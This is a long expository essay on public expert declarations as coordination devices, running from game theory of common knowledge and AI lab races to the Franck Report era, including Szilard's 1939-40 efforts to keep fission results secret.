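# Public Expert Declarations on Dangerous Technologies as Coordination Devices, from the Franck Report to the AI Statements of 2026

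## Common knowledge and why experts sign statements together

An expert declaration is a text that people with special knowledge of a technology sign together, normally for publication, to warn that the technology is dangerous. Atomic physicists, biologists and AI researchers have all issued declarations since 1945. Some only asked for attention, while others asked for a halt to a particular kind of experiment. One of the shortest is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023 with hundreds of signatures. It places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted the statement "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the gravest risks of AI seriously.

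By then most people who followed the field knew that many of its researchers were worried. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have a fairly precise explanation of what a list of names could add. It starts from a distinction between two ways a group can know something.

### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it, even if each thinks she is the only one. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann informally defined an event as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. If K¹ means "everyone in the group knows the fact", K² means "everyone knows that K¹ holds", and so on, then mutual knowledge requires only K¹ and common knowledge requires every level.

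The higher levels can decide what people do, as a puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows. Some friends eat barbecued ribs at a picnic, and two of them, say Ann and Bob, end up with sauce on their faces. Each diner sees every face but her own, so everyone already knows that somebody is messy. The cook now announces that at least one person has sauce on her face, and that he will ring a bell over and over until the messy ones have wiped it off. At the first ring nobody moves. Ann reasons that if her own face were clean, Bob would have seen no sauce anywhere, concluded that the cook meant him, and reached for a napkin at once. He did not, so she must be messy too. Bob reasons the same way about her, and at the second ring both of them wipe their faces. (With three messy diners it takes three rings, with four it takes four.)

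The cook told nobody anything new about the faces. But before he spoke, Ann lacked the second level of knowledge, because she didn't know whether Bob knew that anyone was messy. Her own face might have been clean, and in that case Bob could not have known.

Aumann's formal definition expresses this without an infinite list. It uses chains of states that begin at the true state, where each step leads to a state that one of the two people cannot tell apart from the one before. An event is common knowledge if it holds at every state these chains can reach. At the picnic, one chain runs from "Ann and Bob are messy" to "only Bob is messy", which Ann cannot rule out, and then to "nobody is messy", which Bob could not rule out if only he were messy. The announcement removes that last state.

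Nobody actually thinks through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and critics have taken this as a reason to doubt that common knowledge ever occurs. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), avoided the trouble by defining it through reasons to believe, which a person can have without ever working them out. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, reproduces the definition. A proposition is common knowledge in a population if some state of affairs holds that meets three conditions:

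1. Everyone has reason to believe that this state of affairs holds.
2. It indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that it holds.
3. It indicates the proposition to everyone.

These conditions generate the whole series if people also have reason to think that others draw the same inferences they do. Vromen notes that Lewis later regretted the name, since something can be "common knowledge" in this sense without being true.

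A declaration on the front page of a newspaper meets the first two conditions well. A secret memorandum fails the second, no matter how many officials read it. The Franck Report, in which scientists in Chicago advised the US government on the atomic bomb in June 1945, was such a memorandum. Even a famous text can fail the third condition. If half its readers think the signers are sincerely alarmed and the other half think the signatures are a sales tactic, the signers' beliefs are not common knowledge, even though the text is.

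Publicity has value apart from content, and advertisers pay for it. A viewer of a popular television programme knows that many other people are watching. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, found that popular programmes can charge more per viewer for commercials, and that the companies willing to pay the premium tend to sell goods that people want more when others want them too.

### Two labs

Suppose two AI labs must each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. Each gets a payoff of 4, in arbitrary units, if both restrain themselves, and 2 if both race. A lab that restrains itself while the other races gets 0. The table shows two possible payoffs for a lab that races alone.

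| Lab A's choice | A's payoff if lab B restrains | A's payoff if lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |

In the version with 3, if lab A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, then restraint is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p exceeds 2 + p, which happens when p is above 2/3.

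Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, compares it to two men in a boat with one oar each, where the boat goes in circles if only one man rows. Lewis pointed out that if the hunters always split up to catch rabbits, that habit is as self-sustaining as the hunt, because nobody gains by going after the stag alone. Similarly, two labs that would both prefer joint restraint can keep racing indefinitely because each correctly expects the other to race.

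If racing alone yields 5, racing has an expected value of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that Lab B holds back. Restraint would do better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Lab A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

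A regulator, angry customers or employees who resign could impose a penalty of 2 on any lab that races alone. Racing alone then yields 5 − 2 = 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. With a penalty of k, a lab restrains itself when p is above 2/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 or less achieves nothing, a penalty of 2 gives the threshold of 2/3, and a penalty of 3 lowers it to 1/2. Even then, both labs will race if each expects the other to.

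Common knowledge matters once the labs are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose both are worried enough to be playing the assurance game, but each thinks there is only a 1/2 chance that the other is. A lab with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would race regardless, so neither lab can put the chance of the other's restraint above 1/2. That is below the 2/3 needed for restraint, so both race. Now suppose a go-between privately tells each lab that the other is worried too, and neither learns of the other's conversation. The labs have mutual knowledge that both are worried, but they still race. Lab A believes that B has heard nothing and will race because it still sees only a 1/2 chance that A is worried, and B believes the same of A. An announcement in front of both would remove this obstacle, though it would not by itself make either lab expect restraint.

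Researchers disagree about which game real developers are playing, and the answer probably depends on how large the danger is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states and distinguishes a "Trust" world, which is an assurance game, from a "Preemption" world, which includes the prisoner's dilemma. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria when it is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high.

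### What a declaration can do

A declaration can change the labs' situation by informing readers about the danger, revealing who believes what, proposing an action, or committing the people who sign it.

Information changes the payoffs as the labs see them. Suppose two labs in the prisoner's dilemma learn that a race will lower everyone's expected payoff by 2 units through some disaster, whether one lab races or both do. The payoff for racing alone drops from 5 to 3, for racing together from 2 to 0, and for restraint while the other lab races from 0 to −2. If p is the probability that the other lab restrains itself, the expected payoff is now 4p − 2(1 − p) for restraint and 3p for racing, so restraint is better when p is above 2/3. The news turns the dilemma into an assurance game, as the penalty did, but without requiring anyone to enforce restraint.

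It is less clear how much people should learn from a signature. Aumann imagined two people who each toss the same coin of unknown bias once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange estimates, both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each learns much less from the other's estimate. Readers of a list of a thousand names have the same problem, because they cannot tell whether the signers weighed the evidence separately or all relied on the same few papers.

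Making people's beliefs public affects p, and the 2023 statement mostly did this. The Center for AI Safety explained in its preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, so each could see his rivals' names. But the head of a lab in the prisoner's dilemma can sincerely believe in the danger without intending to hold back.

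Even labs that trust each other need to know what counts as restraint. Lewis gives a similar example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or both waited, they couldn't reconnect. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back, though the opposite rule would have worked almost as well. A declaration that specifies a date, a threshold or a type of experiment can provide such a rule. Game theorists call it a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The 2023 statement didn't provide one, since making extinction risk "a global priority" could mean a research budget, a treaty or a pause.

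Commitment is the hardest of the four to achieve with a signature. Most declarations are cheap talk in the technical sense, meaning that they carry no penalty and bind no one. A signature commits the signer only if breaking the promise would bring a large enough loss, such as of reputation or staff. In the example, the loss must exceed 1. Commitment also depends on what the signer controls. A scientist who promises not to work on a weapon can keep the promise alone, but a retired professor who calls for slower development has no project to slow. The three chief executives who signed the 2023 sentence controlled their companies, but the sentence set no limit on those companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a single lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If that is right, a limit on one company would not have achieved much.

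### The problem of attributing effects

Experts tend to sign declarations soon after an event alarms them, and the same event usually alarms governments and laboratories too. If governments and laboratories then act more carefully, they may be responding to the declaration or to the event itself.

Roussel and colleagues run into this difficulty with the statements of 2023. They list a March open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, the extinction statement two months later, a US executive order on AI safety in October, and a November summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration. They write that expert warnings "triggered" the political action. Their evidence is the order of events, which would fit about as well if governments were responding to the AI systems themselves. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4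 in March 2023, and ministers could see what these systems did without reading a letter. Roussel and colleagues also treat the declarations both as a sign that people saw the danger as growing and as a cause of policy. The Center for AI Safety opened its preamble to the extinction statement by saying that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were "increasingly discussing" the risks of AI.

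In the two-lab example, a declaration makes a difference if it raises p, each lab's estimate of the probability that the other will hold back, from below the threshold to above it, or if it shifts the payoffs. Outsiders can't observe either change directly. If each lab already thought the other 90 per cent likely to hold back, both would have done so without a declaration, and a historian who saw restraint follow the declaration would give it too much credit. In a prisoner's dilemma, changing a lab's belief about the other doesn't help. Selection also makes a declaration's effect harder to judge, because people are most willing to sign promises they already intended to keep. Apparent failures are just as hard to interpret, because a lab that raced after a declaration might have raced harder without it.

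Records of decisions are better evidence of a declaration's effect than dates are. Minutes, letters and budgets can show what the people in charge had planned before the declaration appeared, and sometimes whether they gave it as a reason for changing course. A close match between the text and what people did is also good evidence, for instance when laboratories stop exactly the experiments a declaration lists but continue others that were equally in the news. The best comparison would be between laboratories that had all heard the same alarming news, only some of which had also received the declaration. This comparison is seldom possible, because a danger serious enough for experts to sign a joint declaration is usually news everywhere at once.

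## What game theory and experiments predict about public statements

In the two-lab example, a go-between who privately told each lab that the other was worried achieved nothing, because neither lab knew what the other had heard. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that direct messages between the two sides can also fail, however many confirmations they exchange.

### The electronic mail game

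The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* explains Rubinstein's argument using two people, but it applies equally well to two AI labs, A and B. Suppose there is a 49 per cent chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous enough to put the labs in the assurance game, where each lab holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. There is a 51 per cent chance that the danger is small and the labs are in the prisoner's dilemma, where both race. Only lab A finds out which game they are in. If the danger is great, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's, B's computer confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance ε of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each lab can see only how many messages its own computer has sent.

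1. If A's computer has sent nothing, A knows that the danger is small, and it races.
2. If B's computer has sent nothing, B has received nothing. Either the danger is small (probability 0.51) or A's first message went astray (0.49ε). With ε at 1 per cent, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the danger is small, so B races.
3. If A's computer has sent one message, either that message went astray (ε) or it arrived and B's confirmation went astray (ε(1 − ε)). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B has heard nothing and races. A therefore can't put the chance of B's restraint above 1/2. It needs 2/3, so it races.
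4. If B's computer has sent one message, its confirmation may have gone astray, which would leave A in the position of step 3. This is slightly more likely than the loss of A's reply, so B races too.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages, so both labs race even after a hundred confirmations. An announcement in front of both would have conveyed the same fact without leaving either lab unsure whether the last message had arrived.

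The proof depends on restraint being the riskier choice. If a lab needed only a 40 per cent chance of the other's restraint, A could hold back in step 3. The proof also requires a lot of reasoning, and real people would probably trust each other after three or four replies. Still, *Faulty Communication*, which varies Rubinstein's game, finds that the problem persists when messages are timed more realistically and can arise among larger numbers of people who meet publicly but never all together. Scientists who spread a warning through overlapping seminars and committees are in roughly that position.

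### Small doubts and public signals

In the electronic mail game, the labs doubt whether their messages arrived. They may also be slightly unsure of the payoffs, which matters just as much. In a "global game", each player privately receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in games with two players and two options, only one outcome remains as these errors shrink towards zero, even if the same game has two when the payoffs are known exactly.

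*Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) presents the simplest case. Two people decide whether to invest in a project. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other person invests and θ − 1 if she doesn't. If θ is above 1, each should invest regardless of what the other does, and if θ is below 0, each should stay out. If θ is between 0 and 1, they are in an assurance game.

Now suppose each player sees θ with a small error. A player whose reading is 0 thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower. If it is lower, the other stays out, so investing is worth at most 0 − 1/2 on average, and she stays out too. The same is true at readings slightly above 0. Players with somewhat higher readings have to take this into account, so the range in which people stay out spreads upward until it reaches 1/2. Similarly, a player with a reading of 1 thinks there is at least an even chance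 that the other will invest, so investing is worth at least 1 − 1/2 on average, and the range in which people invest spreads downward to 1/2. Each player therefore invests if her reading is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below, no matter how small the errors are.

Game theorists call the surviving option "risk dominant". It is roughly the best choice for a player who treats everything the other might do as equally likely (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024). In the two-lab game, if each lab thinks the other is as likely to restrain itself as to race, restraint is worth 2 on average and racing is worth 2.5, so racing is risk dominant. Both labs would prefer mutual restraint, but they race because each is slightly unsure how much the other would gain from racing.

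This also means that the penalty for racing alone has to be larger. A penalty of 2 was enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it must exceed 3 to make restraint the risk-dominant choice, because only then does the required probability fall below 1/2. Having more labs doesn't change that threshold. Morris and Shin extend the investment example to a large population in which the payoff rises with the share of people who invest, and the threshold is still 1/2.

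Suppose that both players see the same public announcement about θ in addition to their private readings. If the announcement is precise enough compared with those readings, each player can be confident about what the other believes, and both outcomes become possible again. For the labs, this would mean that after a sufficiently clear public statement of the danger, they could reasonably expect restraint from each other, though racing would remain possible.

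Even a vague public announcement has more influence than its accuracy warrants. Morris and Shin define a "publicity multiplier", which compares how strongly the public signal affects a player's choice with how strongly it would if she cared only about θ and not about what others do. For players on the border between investing and staying out, their formula gives a multiplier of about 2 when public and private signals both have a standard deviation of 1, and nearly 5 when both have a standard deviation of 1/2. They give the example of financial firms that brief hundreds of market participants on one conference call. Such a call moves markets more than separate briefings with the same content, because everyone on the line knows what the others have heard.

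Chwe's work on advertising prices provides better evidence because he sorted products by whether buyers care what others buy before he checked which makers paid the premium for a mass audience. He counted Apple's Macintosh and beer among the products whose buyers do care, but not batteries.

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) varied publicity more directly in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*. Participants played tradespeople who could work alone or with a partner. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a baker could make dinner rolls for a small but safe profit, or hot dog buns, which would earn more only if the butcher made hot dogs. Either each partner heard separately what cooperation would pay, a messenger told both, or a loudspeaker broadcast it to everyone. More people took the risk after the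 loudspeaker broadcast than after either of the other methods. The four experiments involved 1,033 people in all, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category, which would explain how they can respond to it without working through the endless series of beliefs. Steven Pinker, who worked on these experiments, has since applied the idea far more widely in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025), which he summarizes in *From Game Theory to Gossip*. His examples range from money and power to everyday conversation. This breadth is a reason for some caution, because the baker and the butcher in the experiments had a few coins at stake, had no reason to deceive anyone about the loudspeaker, and already knew exactly what they would gain by cooperating.

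### When the public signal is wrong

People who want to match each other give too much weight to whatever they have all seen. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out what this costs. In their model each person wants her action to be close to the true state of the world and also close to what others do. If r is the weight she puts on matching others, her best action is

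(1 − r) × (her estimate of the true state) + r × (her estimate of the average action).

Each person has one public signal with precision α and one private signal with precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, people who also want to match others give it a larger weight, α/(α + β(1 − r)), where r is the share of their concern that goes to matching others. If the two signals are equally precise and r is 3/4, the public signal's weight rises from 1/2 to 4/5. A public statement that overestimates a danger by ten units then makes the average response eight units too high instead of five. This error persists in the average because everyone shares it, while private errors mostly cancel out across a population. Relying this heavily on the public signal is reasonable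 for each person because she correctly expects the others to do the same.

Morris and Shin add that people lose some of their incentive to find things out for themselves. If a laboratory director expects everyone to act on a declaration, an independent assessment of the danger is worth less to her, and she may not pay for one.

Their best-known conclusion is that more precise public information can make everyone worse off on average. But this happens only if β/α is greater than 1/((2r − 1)(1 − r)), which is never below 8, so each person's private information has to be more than eight times as precise as the public signal. The economist Lars Svensson replied in a paper subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, and the arithmetic supports him in most ordinary cases. The exception may be relevant here, since engineers inside an AI company can know far more about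 an unreleased system than the people who sign an open letter about it. Even when public statements do good on average, one that turns out to be wrong does more damage than a private mistake of the same size.

### Thresholds and hidden opinions

So far this section has taken the statement as given, but someone has to be the first to sign it. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions that become easier as more people make them. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. In his example, 100 people who might riot are in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting.

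Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, which raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51. Now the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. He observes that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r.

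Scientists who consider signing a declaration face the same kind of decision, because a lone signer can lose funding or look eccentric, while the thousandth signer risks very little. The length of a list is therefore a poor measure of how worried a profession is. A short list may mean that few people are concerned, or that one person with a low threshold was away. An organiser can address this by collecting promises of the form "I will sign if at least 99 others do" and publishing only when she has enough. In Granovetter's second crowd, this would produce all 100 names, because everybody would join if 99 others did. Even without such promises, one extra signature would restart the process.

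Thresholds are hard to observe because people conceal them. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Timur Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including those who took part. People who disliked their governments had hidden their views, which Kuran calls preference falsification, and so misled one another about the chance of a successful uprising. Opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. If AI researchers or biologists hide their worries because they think their colleagues would disapprove, a declaration can have a large effect without containing any new facts about the technology. But people can also feign worry. Once concern becomes fashionable in a field, some will sign without being concerned, and the list will overstate what its signers are prepared to do.

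### Whether promises mean anything

In the assurance game, a lab earns more if its rival holds back, whether or not it holds back itself. A lab that plans to race therefore has a reason to promise restraint, as does a lab that plans to keep its promise. Aumann made this argument in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs. He concluded that an agreement to cooperate in such a game gives no information about what the players will do.

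Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant" has both properties when two friends want to eat together. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will restrain myself" has neither, since a lab does better by racing even if its rival believes the promise. In the stag hunt, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling, and Aumann thought this was enough to make it not credible.

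Farrell and Rabin saw the force of his argument but suspected that "cheap talk will do a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. A rational listener could treat everything anyone says as noise, but, they remark, "people who think like that tend to eat alone." In the stag hunt, moreover, a hunter who expects her promise to convince the other does best by keeping it.

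Experiments have mostly found that messages help players coordinate. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a game in which the safe option always paid 800 and the cooperative option paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the cooperative outcome 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent when one player could announce a choice, and 90 per cent when both could. However, players in this game had no reason to lie, because anyone who chose the safe option received 800 whatever the other player did.

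Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's case directly with 252 people in Barcelona, who earned about ten dollars each. People were paired anonymously with a new partner each period, and one member of each pair marked a slip of paper to show which option they intended to play. Some groups played without messages, some played a prisoner's dilemma, and in some the sender had to choose an option before writing the message.

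| Game | Order of events | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | No messages | 16% |
| Stag hunt | Message, then choice | 86% |
| Stag hunt | Choice, then message | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Message, then choice | 2% |

In one of Charness's three stag hunts, as in the two-lab game, cooperating is the better choice only if the other player's chance of cooperating is above 2/3. Pairs in that version cooperated 84 per cent of the time with messages and 21 per cent without. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders announced that they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of those did.

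The effect of the order is harder to explain, because the sender's incentives are the same whether the choice comes before or after the message. Joseph Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument would be more convincing when the speaker has already decided. The results support this, though they varied widely. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped cooperating almost completely, and two were still mixed at the end. A chief executive who signs a statement about restraint after ordering the chips for the next training run is like the senders who chose before sending their message, and her competitors may reasonably question whether signing can still change her plans.

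An earlier experiment by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton, which Charness describes, also fit Aumann's argument better. Both players sent messages by computer, and 81 per cent of the messages promised cooperation, but players cooperated only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. Charness later used the same payoffs with one-way written messages and got 84 per cent joint cooperation, so the gap may come from the form of the messages or from the people who took part. Groups larger than two seem to have more trouble coordinating. In experiments by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil that Charness also cites, small fixed groups converged on the best outcome and large groups failed to. All of these players were risking small sums. A company with billions of dollars at stake has much more reason to doubt a promise and much more to gain from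 breaking one, although, unlike the anonymous students, it also has a reputation to lose.

### A danger with no clear edge

The players in these games knew exactly what counted as cooperation, but with dangerous technologies it is often unclear how much restraint would be enough. Suppose ten players can pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50 units, and they know the fund must reach 150. If each pays 15, nobody gains by holding back, because a player who pays one unit less triggers the disaster and loses 50.

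If the players instead know only that the required total is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping back one unit raises the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which costs a player at most half a unit on average, so each player does better by keeping it. Since everyone can reason this way, nobody pays, even though payments of 20 each would have saved them all from losing 50.

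This is a serious problem for declarations about AI, because nobody knows at what point a system would become uncontrollable. A more frightening description of the disaster doesn't necessarily help. In the example, the players would still keep their money if the disaster cost each of them 90 units, and only a loss above 100 would change their minds. An agreed limit may help more, such as one on a type of experiment or on the computing power for a training run. It can work as a focal point even if it is somewhat arbitrary and doesn't match the real threshold, provided that crossing it brings a foreseeable penalty.

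### Six conditions

These results suggest conditions under which a declaration could change what laboratories or states do. A declaration can fail to meet one of them and still have some effect, since students in Barcelona kept promises that nobody could enforce. But for each condition, coordination broke down in a model or an experiment where it was not met.

1. The statement is public. Private warnings leave each party unsure what the others know, as in the electronic mail game, and people took the risk of cooperating more often after a loudspeaker announcement than after a messenger's visit.
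2. It reaches the right audience, meaning the people who can actually start or stop the work. A text that every academic has read does little if the rival company's board or the other country's defence ministry has not seen it, or doesn't know that its counterparts have.
3. Incentives reward matching others. Messages helped enormously in the stag hunt and hardly at all in the prisoner's dilemma, where a declaration would first have to change the payoffs.
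4. It names a specific act, such as a type of experiment to stop or a date to stop by. Otherwise people who agree about the danger can still expect different things of each other.
5. The signatures are credible. They mean more if the signers have something to lose by breaking their word, have not already committed themselves to the opposite course, and would not have signed anyway for the sake of appearances.
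6. There is a way to check compliance.

The last condition comes from repeated games. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each can threaten to go back to full production for good if the other cheats. Two labs with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs could do the same. Suppose they play once a month and value each month's payoff at 90 per cent of the previous month's. Joint restraint earns 4 a month. A lab that secretly races earns 5 a month until the other notices, and 2 a month from then on. If n is the number of months before detection, restraint pays when

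4 ≥ 5(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 2 × 0.9ⁿ,

which holds up to n = 10. If cheating comes to light within ten months, the labs can sustain restraint even though each month on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. If it takes eleven, they can't. The calculation assumes that there will still be a contest to return to. A lab that could win the race outright within ten months would have little to fear from retaliation afterwards, and then inspectors would have to find out much sooner.

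### How a warning could start a race

Explaining why a technology is dangerous usually requires explaining how powerful it is. Readers of a declaration who had never thought about a weapon or an AI system may learn that it is feasible and that leading experts take it seriously. The theory therefore also allows for a declaration to encourage the development its signers want to restrain.

In the earlier example, news that any race would lower each lab's payoff by 2 on average turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a threshold of 2/3. Suppose the announcement also convinces the labs that the prize for racing alone is larger than they thought by g. The threshold then becomes 2/(3 − g). If g is 1/2, it rises to 4/5. If g is 1 or more, no degree of trust is enough, and both labs race. An announcement can therefore fail to produce any restraint even if it raises the labs' estimate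 of the expected harm by twice as much as their estimate of the prize.

An announcement can change a lab's behaviour even if the lab doesn't believe it. Suppose lab B thinks the experts are exaggerating and would be content to hold back. If B sees a 40 per cent chance that the announcement will tempt lab A to race, it can put the chance of A's restraint at 60 per cent at most. That is below even the original threshold of 2/3, so B races. Morris and Shin find the same effect in their investment example. When the public signal is bad, players who rely almost entirely on their own, more accurate readings still become reluctant to invest, because each expects the other to have seen something slightly worse.

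Several of the six conditions make this danger greater. Wide publicity and distinguished signatures spread news of the technology's power as effectively as news of its risks, and the organisations that a call for restraint needs to reach are the ones that could build the technology. Which of the two outcomes follows depends mainly on whether the text gives readers something definite to do together and a way to tell whether others are doing it. Keeping a warning secret does not reliably prevent the danger, because the warning can persuade the government that receives it to start its own project. Physicists who feared a German bomb urged President Roosevelt to do this in 1939.

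The two predictions imply different historical evidence. If a declaration coordinated restraint, officials and laboratory directors should have stopped or postponed particular projects and referred to what they expected others to do. If it started a race, new projects and larger budgets should have followed, and the people who approved them should have cited the technology's power, or a rival's likely interest in it, as their reason.

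## Atomic scientists from 1939 to 1946: secrecy, the Franck Report and the first public campaign

Before Leo Szilard helped to persuade Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb, he tried to stop physicists from publishing the results that would make one possible. In 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis to England, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike further nuclei. Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what followed in *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves, in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". His British colleagues disliked secrecy and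 thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the version he had in mind then.

### The attempt to withhold results in 1939

In January 1939 Szilard, then in New York, heard that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split at least one more nucleus, a chain reaction would be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction unlikely and saw no reason to alarm anyone. Szilard wanted to take precautions as if it were certain.

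On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris he believed to be working on fission. He said he might cable if physicists in America agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy, so Joliot had good reason to expect him to publish. No cable came, and in March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

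Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia papers, but once the French note appeared he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit, but the journals would delay printing them. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts.

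The plan handled the incentives fairly well. Physicists could stay silent without losing priority, and Szilard argued that any group that kept publishing would fall behind, because the others would see its results without sharing theirs with it. Two leading British physicists promised support within days. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, as did a group in Washington that had also detected neutrons.

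Joliot's group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported the Washington work. This was a misunderstanding, since the Washington group had seen only stray delayed neutrons, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, but Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish.

Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of 1945, attributed the refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart found several other reasons in the later recollections of Joliot's colleagues. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, had only two refugees behind it. Weart thinks they might have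 taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. The Paris group didn't know how many people had already agreed, so they underestimated the others' restraint. But better information might not have been enough, because they also expected the Germans and Soviets to find out anyway.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, though the true figure is about 2.5. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Other physicists would presumably have found the number before long, so silence could at most have delayed the programmes. Still, the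 episode is unusually direct evidence that news of a technology's feasibility can start rival projects.

### How the journals went quiet in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America did not. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design in February 1940. When Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and so could be used to build a reactor, Szilard asked Fermi to keep that secret too. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group's work, eventually sided with Szilard. The US government's uranium committee declined to impose rules. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

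In June, two Berkeley physicists published a discovery that was the first step towards plutonium, without realising its importance for fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just become chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send him every paper related to fission before printing it. His committee would let harmless papers through and circulate sensitive ones privately, to be published later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks American fission research had disappeared from the journals.

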